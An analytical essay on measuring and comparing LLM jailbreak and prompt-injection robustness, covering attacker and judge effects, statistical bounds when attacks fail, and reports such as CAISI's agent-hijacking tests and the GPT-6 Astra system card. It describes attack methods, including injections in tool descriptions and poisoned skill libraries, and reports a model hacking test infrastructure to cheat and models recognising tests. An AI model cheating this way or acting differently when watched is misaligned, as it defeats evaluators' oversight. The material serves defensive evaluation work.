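*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) ran eight attacker models against the same two targets, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. It tested faithfulness to a text, not refusals. The attacker reads a short passage and writes questions meant to draw out an answer that the passage doesn't support, for example by including a false premise about where the Normans came from. The attacker doesn't receive the target's replies. Three judge models vote on each answer. Every attacker wrote three questions for each of 500 passages, so each ASR in the table comes from 1,500 questions. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

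| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5% (1.8–3.4) | 1.7% (1.1–2.4) |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.5% (1.9–3.5) | 2.2% (1.6–3.1) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.2% (3.3–5.3) | 2.9% (2.2–3.9) |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.9% (3.9–6.1) | 4.3% (3.4–5.5) |
| Command-R | 5.6% (4.5–6.9) | 5.4% (4.4–6.7) |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 7.5% (6.2–8.9) | 6.7% (5.5–8.0) |
| Qwen2-72B | 6.7% (5.5–8.0) | 7.3% (6.1–8.8) |
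| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.3% (8.8–11.9) | 13.0% (11.4–14.8) |

The 70B model looks more robust under six attackers and less robust under the other two, Qwen2-72B and Phi-3.5-mini. The two targets' intervals overlap in every row, but a difference can be significant even when intervals overlap slightly. An ordinary test on the published rates gives p ≈ 0.02 for Phi-3.5-mini and no p-value below 0.05 for the others. With eight rows, there is about a 15% chance of at least one p-value of 0.02 or lower even if the targets don't differ.

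For a ranking, it matters more whether the odds ratio between the 70B and 8B models varies by attacker. A standard test for such variation across all eight rows gives p ≈ 0.06, which suggests but doesn't establish that the order changes. Averaged over the attackers, the two targets are nearly tied, at 5.5% and 5.4%.

The ranking of the attackers is much steadier, and only Phi-3.5-MoE and Qwen2-72B swap places between the two targets. Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest of the eight, was clearly the strongest attacker, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the capability gap. Perhaps a small model writes more muddled questions, or questions that the passage can't answer, which make the target more likely to fill in what is missing. If so, doing well on this test has little to do with the persuasion that works in a jailbreak.

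Changing the judge reversed the ranking much more clearly than changing the attacker did. With Llama-3.1-8B as the only judge, the 8B target failed 15.9% of the time and the 70B target 18.7%. With Llama-3.1-70B as the only judge, the figures were 12.4% and 10.6%. The intervals don't overlap in either case. Each judge gave its own model the lower failure rate, as favouritism would produce. Alotaibi and colleagues cite the first pair of figures as a sign that a larger model isn't necessarily more robust, but that conclusion depends on using the 8B model as the judge.

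### A different kind of attack

Changing the attack method can alter a ranking more than changing the model that writes the prompts. *aiXamine* (2026), which describes a suite of safety tests, reports robustness scores (higher is better) for three kinds of attack: the adaptive method PAIR, direct jailbreak prompts, and requests hidden in ciphers.

| Model | PAIR | Direct jailbreaks | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
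| Claude-4.5 | 96.0 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 98.8 | 96.8 |
| Claude-3.5 | 41.0 | 99.1 | 71.6 |
| Grok 4 | 23.0 | 96.8 | 99.7 |

Claude-3.5 is well ahead of Grok 4 under PAIR but far behind it on ciphers. Among the nine API models listed, 10 of the 36 pairs reverse order between those two tests. Only four pairs reverse order between PAIR and the direct jailbreaks, and the two models in each of those pairs scored within about a point of each other on the direct jailbreaks. Claude-4.5 ranks first of the nine on all three tests.

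The suite's overall score is the average of the three tests. Claude-3.5 ranks third of the nine models under PAIR but fifth overall, because its cipher test score lowers its average. Readers worried about persistent attackers would reasonably weight the tests differently from readers worried about encoded requests, and would get different rankings.

In prompt injection, moving the same text to a different place can be enough to change how models rank. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo's tasks, with the same malicious instruction in either a tool's output or its description, which the agent reads before deciding which tool to use. Gemini-3-Flash followed the instruction 8.8% of the time in tool outputs and 74.6% in descriptions, while GPT-4.1 followed it 54.9% of the time in outputs and 6.8% in descriptions.

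Between the ranking for tool outputs and the ranking for descriptions, 35 of the 78 pairs of models changed places (44.9%, 95% interval 39.7% to 52.6%). Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs, so in this group of models, knowing the ranking for tool outputs barely helps predict the ranking for descriptions.

This probably isn't noise. When Sakib and colleagues used three sets of tasks to predict where each model would be weaker on a fourth set, they were right 76.9% of the time. Testing only tool outputs underestimated a model's worse rate by a median of only 1.4 percentage points. The average was 9.1 points, mostly because of two models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4.

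An attacker who knows a model will choose its weaker entry point, so a fairer ranking uses the higher of each model's two rates. That ranking still differs from the tool-output ranking on 15 of the 78 pairs.

### When the attack fits the task

In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that write their own tools, called skills, and store them in a library for later use. An attacker plants a few malicious skills in the library. When the agent looks there for examples, it may copy the malicious code into a new skill. The attack's success rate is the share of tasks on which this happens.

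When the planted skills had general descriptions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the most vulnerable of six models, while GPT-OSS and MiniMax tied as the least vulnerable. Wu and colleagues then rewrote only the skills' names and descriptions to match a particular kind of task, such as checking configuration files. This made every model more vulnerable and changed the ranking, with Qwen3 now the most vulnerable and MiniMax in the middle. The retrieval step worked the same way for all six models, so the new ranking reflects how readily each one copied what it found. The general rates seem to come from 153 tasks and the targeted rates from 85, so the change of tasks may explain some of the difference in ranking.

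The ranking also changed with the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, the attack succeeded on 41.8% of tasks against DeepSeek and 20.3% against MiniMax. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it succeeded on 24.6% and 30.7%, respectively. DeepSeek was clearly less robust than MiniMax on Verified, but with only 114 tasks on Pro, the reversal there could be chance.

Other evidence suggests more stable differences between models. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found the same order among four model families in two successive generations. Claude was the most resistant to jailbreaks and Pixtral the least, with GPT and Qwen in between. This order is based on jailbreak rates averaged over English and Mexican Spanish prompts and over different kinds of input, and the paper warns that results in English may not represent those in other languages. The choice of prompt accounted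 for more of the variation in results than the choice of model, so a test with few prompts could easily get the order wrong.

### Noise that looks like an attacker effect

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that common test sets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that researchers often use a fraction of those. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Two equally robust models could therefore rank in opposite orders under two attackers, with differences in success rate well within that range.

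A single run of an adaptive attack is noisier still. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested one attacker against four defences, each with several target models, for thirty rounds per pairing. Three runs against the weakest defence with the same target, apparently GPT-4o, gave attack success rates of 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200. If the rounds were independent and each succeeded at the average rate of 13%, only about 1.4% of runs would have no successes. But the attacker received hints from earlier rounds, so an early success or failure could influence the rest of the run. Thirty such rounds therefore contain less information than thirty independent attempts, and a tester has to repeat the whole run to see how much the result varies.

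In the same experiment, the target mattered more than anything else. With the weakest defence, the attacker never succeeded against one target, apparently Gemini 2.5 Pro, but succeeded in 70% of rounds against the small model Ministral 3B. How much the defences differed also depended on the target. On Ministral, a three-stage classifier stopped every attack, while a minimal filter let through 63% or 70%, depending on the model behind it. On the more robust target, attacks succeeded between 0% and 3% of the time against all four defences. Shen and colleagues found that in one run the minimal filter had a perfect defence rate without blocking anything, because the target itself refused all thirty attacks.

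Small technical errors can also favour one target. The GCG attack searches for text that makes the target begin its answer with a set phrase. Llama 2 puts an invisible space token before each answer, and when Beyer and colleagues left it out of that phrase, GCG's success rate fell from 91% to 63%. This mistake would make Llama 2 look more robust than it is in a comparison with a model that has no such token. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of prompt format, filtering and numerical precision, and leaving out the system prompt cut it to 47%.

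### Judges that treat targets differently

A judge can make one target look less robust than another even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true ASR is 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of the real successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, which gives a measured ASR of 60%.

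Beyer and colleagues found that an automated judge's errors had probably exaggerated the gap between OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a published comparison on 313 harmful prompts. According to the judge, o1 resisted about 87.5% of the prompts and Claude 78.9%, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). With human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had underestimated both models' robustness, but Claude's by more than twice as much. The p-values are approximate because Beyer and colleagues read the automated figures off a chart and used a test that ignores that both models faced the same prompts.

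They also compared two popular judges on over five million answers. The gap between the attack success rates based on each judge reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. The gap varied widely even among four models descended from Mistral 7B. An attacker that makes targets write in an unusual style could therefore change the judge's scores, and so the ranking, without changing how often each target actually complies.

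*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges do little better than chance on answers to adversarial prompts, based on 6,642 human labels. In one comparison, the random-variation attack Best-of-N appeared strongest but came last after a correction for false positives. The main result probably understates judges' accuracy in general, because people labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that judges classify easily. But the flagged answers determine the ASR, and the judges' accuracy on them depended on the combination of attack and target. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong verdict.

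### When can two success rates be compared at all?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must validly measure its own quantity. In their analogy, nobody would compare one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate, however large the trials. Researchers do something similar when they compare a best-of-many ASR with a single-attempt ASR.

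Sampling settings can produce the same mismatch. For Llama 2 models, the single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% over most settings. But the ASR with 49 attempts rose with temperature (how random the answers are), because more requests had a small chance of success. Two targets tested at different temperatures could therefore swap ranks even with the same attacker and budget.

A high attack success rate (ASR) doesn't always mean the attacker contributed much. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama-2-7B 50 times at a high temperature, and the judge marked at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study reached 88% with about the same number of attempts, though with a somewhat different judge. A comparison of attackers should therefore include plain requests, repeated as often as the budget allows.

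The requests also need checking, because answering a harmless one lowers a model's measured robustness without making the model less robust. In the same earlier study, ten requests were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of the ten, and clearly would not for two.

They recommend starting with a precise threat model, including what counts as a success and which requests an attacker is likely to make. Without one, there is no correct ranking of the models.

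### Designing a fair comparison

Every target should face the same attackers, and these should differ in method as well as model family. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, also held up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same opening phrase, according to Beyer and colleagues. It remained vulnerable to PAIR, which depends less on that phrase. In a panel of GCG-like attacks, R2D2 would have ranked highly against each one for the same reason.

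Each attacker should also have had the same amount of practice, if any, on every target. Otherwise the test partly measures the attacker's familiarity with the target. The attacker should use each target's correct prompt format and opening phrase. Budgets should match as well. Beyer and colleagues suggest fixing either the effort or the success rate, then comparing the other.

Because the targets face the same requests, the analysis should compare them request by request. Suppose an attacker breaks X on 40 of 200 requests and Y on 56. A test that treats these as separate samples gives p ≈ 0.06. But if the attacker broke both targets on 34 requests, only X on 6 and only Y on 22, a paired test (McNemar's test) gives p ≈ 0.003. This test uses only the 28 requests on which the outcomes differed, since shared successes and failures don't help show which target is safer. Pairing helps because it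 removes the effect of large differences in difficulty between requests. It works even if an adaptive attacker writes different prompts for each target, as long as the underlying requests are the same.

People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts separately for each target and attacker. Beyer and colleagues suggest about 100 answers for any new method. This sample is enough to catch a large bias but not to confirm a ranking that depends on a difference of two or three points.

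The tester can then plot each target's ASR against attacker strength instead of reporting a single number. Attacker strength should be measured on a separate set of targets, because using the same results for both axes would build in part of the relationship. A target whose curve stays below another's throughout is the more robust of the two across the range tested. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) recommends similar curves for image classifiers, after showing that rankings at one attack size can mislead. A second set of curves can show how ASR grows with the number of attempts. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, 50 attempts on each of 159 requests gave almost as good an estimate of the spread of difficulty as 1,000 attempts on each.

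Testing every model against every attacker is expensive. With eight attackers, five target models, 200 requests and 50 attempts per request, a single run takes 400,000 attempts. But large differences show up in small tests, so a tester can start with a few dozen requests and spend the rest of the budget on pairs of models that score close together or whose ranking seems to change with attacker strength. If the ranking does change, the better choice depends on how strong an attacker the buyer expects.

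## What can be claimed when the attackers find nothing?

When no attack works in a test, the developer can report that the attackers in that test failed. To call the model robust is to predict that other people's attacks will fail too, and that prediction depends on several assumptions.

When the attackers find nothing, the claim that the system would withstand the adversary its developer expects rests on several assumptions. The attackers must be at least as strong as that adversary in capability, training and access. They must also differ enough from one another, and have a large enough budget, to try most of what it would try. The judge must detect successful attacks. The system tested must be the one people will use, with the same safeguards, and must behave in the test as it does in use. The last assumption is getting harder to defend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports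 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

When one of these assumptions fails, a vulnerable model can still get a perfect robustness score. Yin and colleagues' fixed template and untrained attacker never broke GPT-6-Luna, but their trained attacker broke it in nearly half of cases.

A tester can catch some bad tests with a positive control, which means running the same attackers against a target that ought to fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from a test without an attacker. The models worked on extremely hard hacking exercises, where they could cheat by breaking into part of the test's own infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. Sol's attacks show that the test can detect cheating, which makes Astra's zero informative. OpenAI warns that the test covered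 only two planted services, and that Astra might not respect every boundary elsewhere. A positive control can't show that an attacker is strong enough, since a weak attacker can break a weak target.

### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose an attacker makes n independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest success rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

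p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 300 failed attempts, the tester can claim a success rate below 1%. That rate may still be too high against repeated attempts, as the table shows for an adversary who makes 100 of the same kind.

| Attempts without a success | Highest rate not ruled out | Adversary's chance of success at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
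| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

To bound this adversary's chance of success at 1%, the tester needs about 30,000 failed attempts, or 300 times the adversary's budget. The tester could instead treat a whole campaign of 100 queries as one trial and run 300 campaigns, each on a different request. This takes the same number of queries and gives the same bound, but the queries within a campaign no longer have to be independent, so the method also works for attackers that learn from the target's replies.

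The number of requests matters as much as the number of attempts. Suppose the 300 attempts were spread evenly over ten requests. If each request either always succeeds or never does, the test amounts to ten trials, and up to 26% of such requests could be breakable.

A judge that misses successes also weakens the bound, raising it to about 3/(n × TPR), where TPR is the share of real successes it catches. Llama Guard caught 53% of the jailbreaks in Chao and colleagues' check. At that rate, a bound of 1% would become 1.9%.

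The most important limit is that p is an average over the attacks that one attacker tends to write. If that attacker never uses ciphers, even a million failures provide no information about ciphers. Running more attackers helps less than you would expect from the total number of attempts. If five attackers each fail 300 times, the 1,500 failures put the success rate of an even mixture of the five below 0.2%. But a real adversary would use the best of the five, and the bound on that attacker's success rate is still 1%.

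*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much those habits matter. The attacker model received instructions that combined a harmful request with jailbreak tactics, all from a public collection. One request and two tactics can be combined in over 8 trillion ways, and each experiment had 10,000 trials, about a billionth of that number. With random combinations, the attacker succeeded in 8.8% of trials against Llama-3-70B. When a small network learned from earlier trials which combinations to choose, the same attacker reached 45%. The network picked the requests as well as the tactics, so some of that increase may have come from choosing requests that the target was more willing to answer.

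The attacker in this 2026 study was Mixtral-8x7B, a model from 2023. Zymet and colleagues chose it because earlier analyses, including Chao and colleagues' comparison of three attackers, had found it superior. An old attacker is good enough for comparing two ways of writing instructions. But if Mixtral had failed against a 2026 model, that would be weak evidence that the model could resist the attackers it will face.

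### Estimating the failures that nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish from one catch, releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. This is called capture-recapture, and a tester can do the same with two attackers. Suppose each attacker breaks the target on 40 requests, 20 of which are the same. Attacker B found half of A's failures. If B's search was independent of A's, it probably found about half of all the failures there are, so its 40 imply a total of 80:

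estimated total = (A's failures × B's failures) / failures in common = (40 × 40) / 20 = 80

The two attackers have found 60 different failures, so about 20 remain.

Now suppose that B is a close relative of A and tends to succeed on the same requests, so they have 32 failures in common. The formula then gives a total of 50. The attackers have found 48 different failures, so the tester concludes that only two are left, when there are really 32. The model hasn't changed, and each attacker is as successful as before.

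Two attackers can miss the same requests even if they don't share weights. Against Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kritz and colleagues' two strong attackers broke 182 and 163 of 200 requests, with 152 in common. The formula gives an estimate of 195 breakable requests, two more than the 193 they broke between them. But both attackers used the same nine human-written strategies, so both would miss any request that resists those nine but would yield to a tenth.

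Even unrelated attackers can give an estimate that is far too low, because some failures are easier to find than others. If there are 20 easy failures that every attacker finds and 180 hard ones that each attacker has a 10% chance of finding, two independent attackers would find about 38 each, with about 22 in common. The formula would then give about 66 failures instead of 200.

Very different attackers can cause the opposite error. If one relies on persuasion and the other on ciphers, they may find fewer of the same failures than expected by chance, which makes the estimate too high. For a safety claim, an overestimate is better than an underestimate.

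The method fails when neither attacker finds anything, since it then divides zero by zero. It is most useful before the developer has fixed the known failures, or with some safeguards switched off.

"Coverage" can also mean coverage of known attacks, which is easier to measure. For example, OpenAI describes improving its safeguards' coverage of the universal jailbreaks that its automated red-teaming had found. This kind of coverage can reach 100% no matter how many attacks remain undiscovered.

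### From 11% to 81% with the same model

A US government test published in January 2025 produced a reassuring figure that depended on old attacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested an agent built on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used AgentDojo, whose developers had found this model among the most resistant to planted instructions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

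Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, using a random selection of tasks in a simulated office, and tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so measured robustness fell from 89% to 19%. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments, which the red-teamers hadn't used to develop them.

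The 11% figure was correct for the older attacks, which the upgraded model resisted much better than its predecessor did. A buyer worried only about people who copy published attacks could have relied on it. The figure was misleading only as a forecast of what a team with time to study the model could do.

CAISI also made 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The agent often ran a malicious script, which could enable further attacks, but much less often stole data in bulk. A single average doesn't show these differences, so anyone who claims that attackers found nothing should say what harm the attackers were trying to cause.

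Before testing, CAISI fixed various bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios. Bugs matter especially when no attack succeeds, because a scenario where a bug makes the attack impossible looks the same as one where the target resisted.

Based on this work, CAISI recommends that evaluators keep improving the shared test frameworks, adapt the attacks to each new system, look at results task by task and allow repeated attempts. The recommendations include no threshold above which a model counts as robust.

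A later, larger contest tested the same idea. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and that they broke every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse wasn't true. A tester who replays old attacks should therefore choose ones that have worked on the most robust models available. Attacks that have beaten only weak models will probably fail against a strong one, so their failure is little evidence that it is robust.

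### Who attacked the latest models?

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra discloses a fair amount about its attackers. One jailbreak test uses a fixed set of prompts that GPT-Red and other attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training data, but the description of the test doesn't give that attacker's lineage. If it is another GPT model with similar training, it may miss many of the same attacks that GPT-Red misses.

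The choice of prompts also favours Astra in comparisons. OpenAI says it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse, because the attackers had designed the prompts to break earlier models. Any model the attackers hadn't been working on would have had some advantage.

A second test uses attackers that adapt their approach over several turns. OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it withstands all n attempts, and plots the success rate for different values of n so that readers can choose the one that matches the threat. OpenAI calls this a "worst-case" success rate, but it covers only n attempts by OpenAI's attackers, not every attacker the threat model allows. OpenAI describes these attackers as held out and quite different from those used in training, which makes this test the card's best evidence of general improvement against jailbreaks.

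In OpenAI's GPT-Red tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in outside material, up from 96.23%. The remaining 0.21% is the attacker's average success rate per query. If every injection had that same chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who planted 1,000 would have an 88% chance of at least one getting through.

Gray Swan, an outside testing company, also ran 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions. It estimated a success rate within 15 attempts per scenario of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's rate of 0.21% would give at most about 3% over 15 independent attempts. The outside attacks therefore seem to have worked better than those of OpenAI's own attacker, although they came from competitions held months before Astra's release. This isn't a controlled comparison, because Gray Swan chose the attacks and its scenarios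 differ from OpenAI's. But the result is what we would expect if some of Astra's resistance is specific to GPT-Red.

According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, the company keeps the attacker internal so that real attackers can't use its skills. Outsiders therefore can't check GPT-Red's figures directly, and the weight of its failures against a new model depends on how much readers trust OpenAI's account of them.

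Anthropic also uses Gray Swan's tests and reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. A shared outside tester makes it easier to compare developers, but if Gray Swan's contestants and tools miss some kind of attack, the external results for both companies' models will miss it too.

Another figure for Anthropic's models shows why the unit matters. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Fable 5 reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, the model is very hard to break. If it is the average success rate per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts at each scenario could break anywhere from 0.41% to 56% of them, depending on how evenly the successes are spread across scenarios.

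A claim also has to identify exactly what the testers attacked. Astra's 99.79% doesn't apply to its cheaper relatives, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (鲍) reports that they scored 97.13% and 95.80% on indirect prompt injections, so Luna failed about 20 times as often as Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. An attack on Fable may fail because of those safeguards and might still work on Mythos.

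SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same weights but different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). All versions with the full production safeguards refused SecureBio's requests for help with evading screening. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused, so the classifiers had been hiding a weakness in the model itself.

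After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task. That is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem SecureBio found, but weaker evidence about related requests, because the test that confirmed the fix had also revealed the problem. For the same reason, a tester who applies the 3/n rule should count only new attempts made after the last fix.

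### When does a claim expire?

A test in which every attack failed remains an accurate record, but it becomes less useful as a forecast when someone builds a better attacker, even if the tested model stays the same. Under the capability-gap formula's stated median slope, an attacker whose MMLU-Pro score rose from 0.62 to 0.82 would have about six times the odds of success, which would raise a 1% success rate to almost 6%. The formula is too rough to set a date when a claim stops being reliable, but it suggests that one new generation of attacker models could eliminate most of the claim's safety margin.

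Models also change, and a new version can be less robust than the last. OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and changed when both models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz thinks the change only partly solved the problem. A developer therefore can't apply a claim about one version to the next without repeating the test.

A defensible claim would include its own limits. Here is an invented example:

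> From 2 to 13 November 2026, two attackers tried to get working help with 1,000 fraud requests from Model X, version 3, with its production safeguards on. One was an open Qwen model trained against X for this purpose. The other was a frontier model from an unrelated developer. Each had 100 queries per request and saw only X's replies. A judge that caught 90% of successes in a sample checked by people found no successes by either attacker. With 95% confidence, each attacker's success rate on requests like these was below 0.33%. Each attacker had succeeded against version 2 on at least 8% of the same requests. This claim lapses on 1 March 2027, or earlier if X changes or a clearly stronger attacker becomes available.

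The 0.33% is 3/(1,000 × 0.9), counting each campaign of 100 queries as one trial. The result for version 2 is the positive control. The fixed date accounts for new attacks that the developer hasn't heard about.

The definition of "working help" would need a page of its own, because developers and attackers can disagree about what counts as success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak. Nobody can settle such a dispute from the claim itself unless the developer defined success before the test.

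### Is such a narrow claim worth making?

This claim doesn't settle whether the model is safe, which is the question people care about. Other kinds of security rely on similarly limited claims. Testers rate a burglar-resistant safe by how many minutes it withstands skilled people with specified tools. The rating doesn't mean that the safe is impossible to open, but it helps a jeweller decide how quickly the guards need to arrive.

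A bounded claim can guide the same kind of decision. If a provider reliably suspends accounts after 20 suspicious requests, a bound that holds for 100 queries leaves a comfortable margin against any one account. If an attacker can open new accounts freely, the provider has to fix that first. Many real attackers also reuse attacks already in circulation, so the drop from 27.0% to 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks probably means fewer successful attacks in practice, even if a more determined team could do better.

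But the stated adversary has to include everyone who might attack. If 10,000 people each have an independent 0.01% chance of finding a jailbreak, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Anyone who finds one can publish it, and some attacks in the contest that CAISI analysed worked across many scenarios and models. For a harm that matters even if it happens only once, the budget in the claim should be the combined effort of all likely attackers. A developer that has published a model's weights can neither limit that effort by suspending accounts nor recall the copies when the claim lapses.
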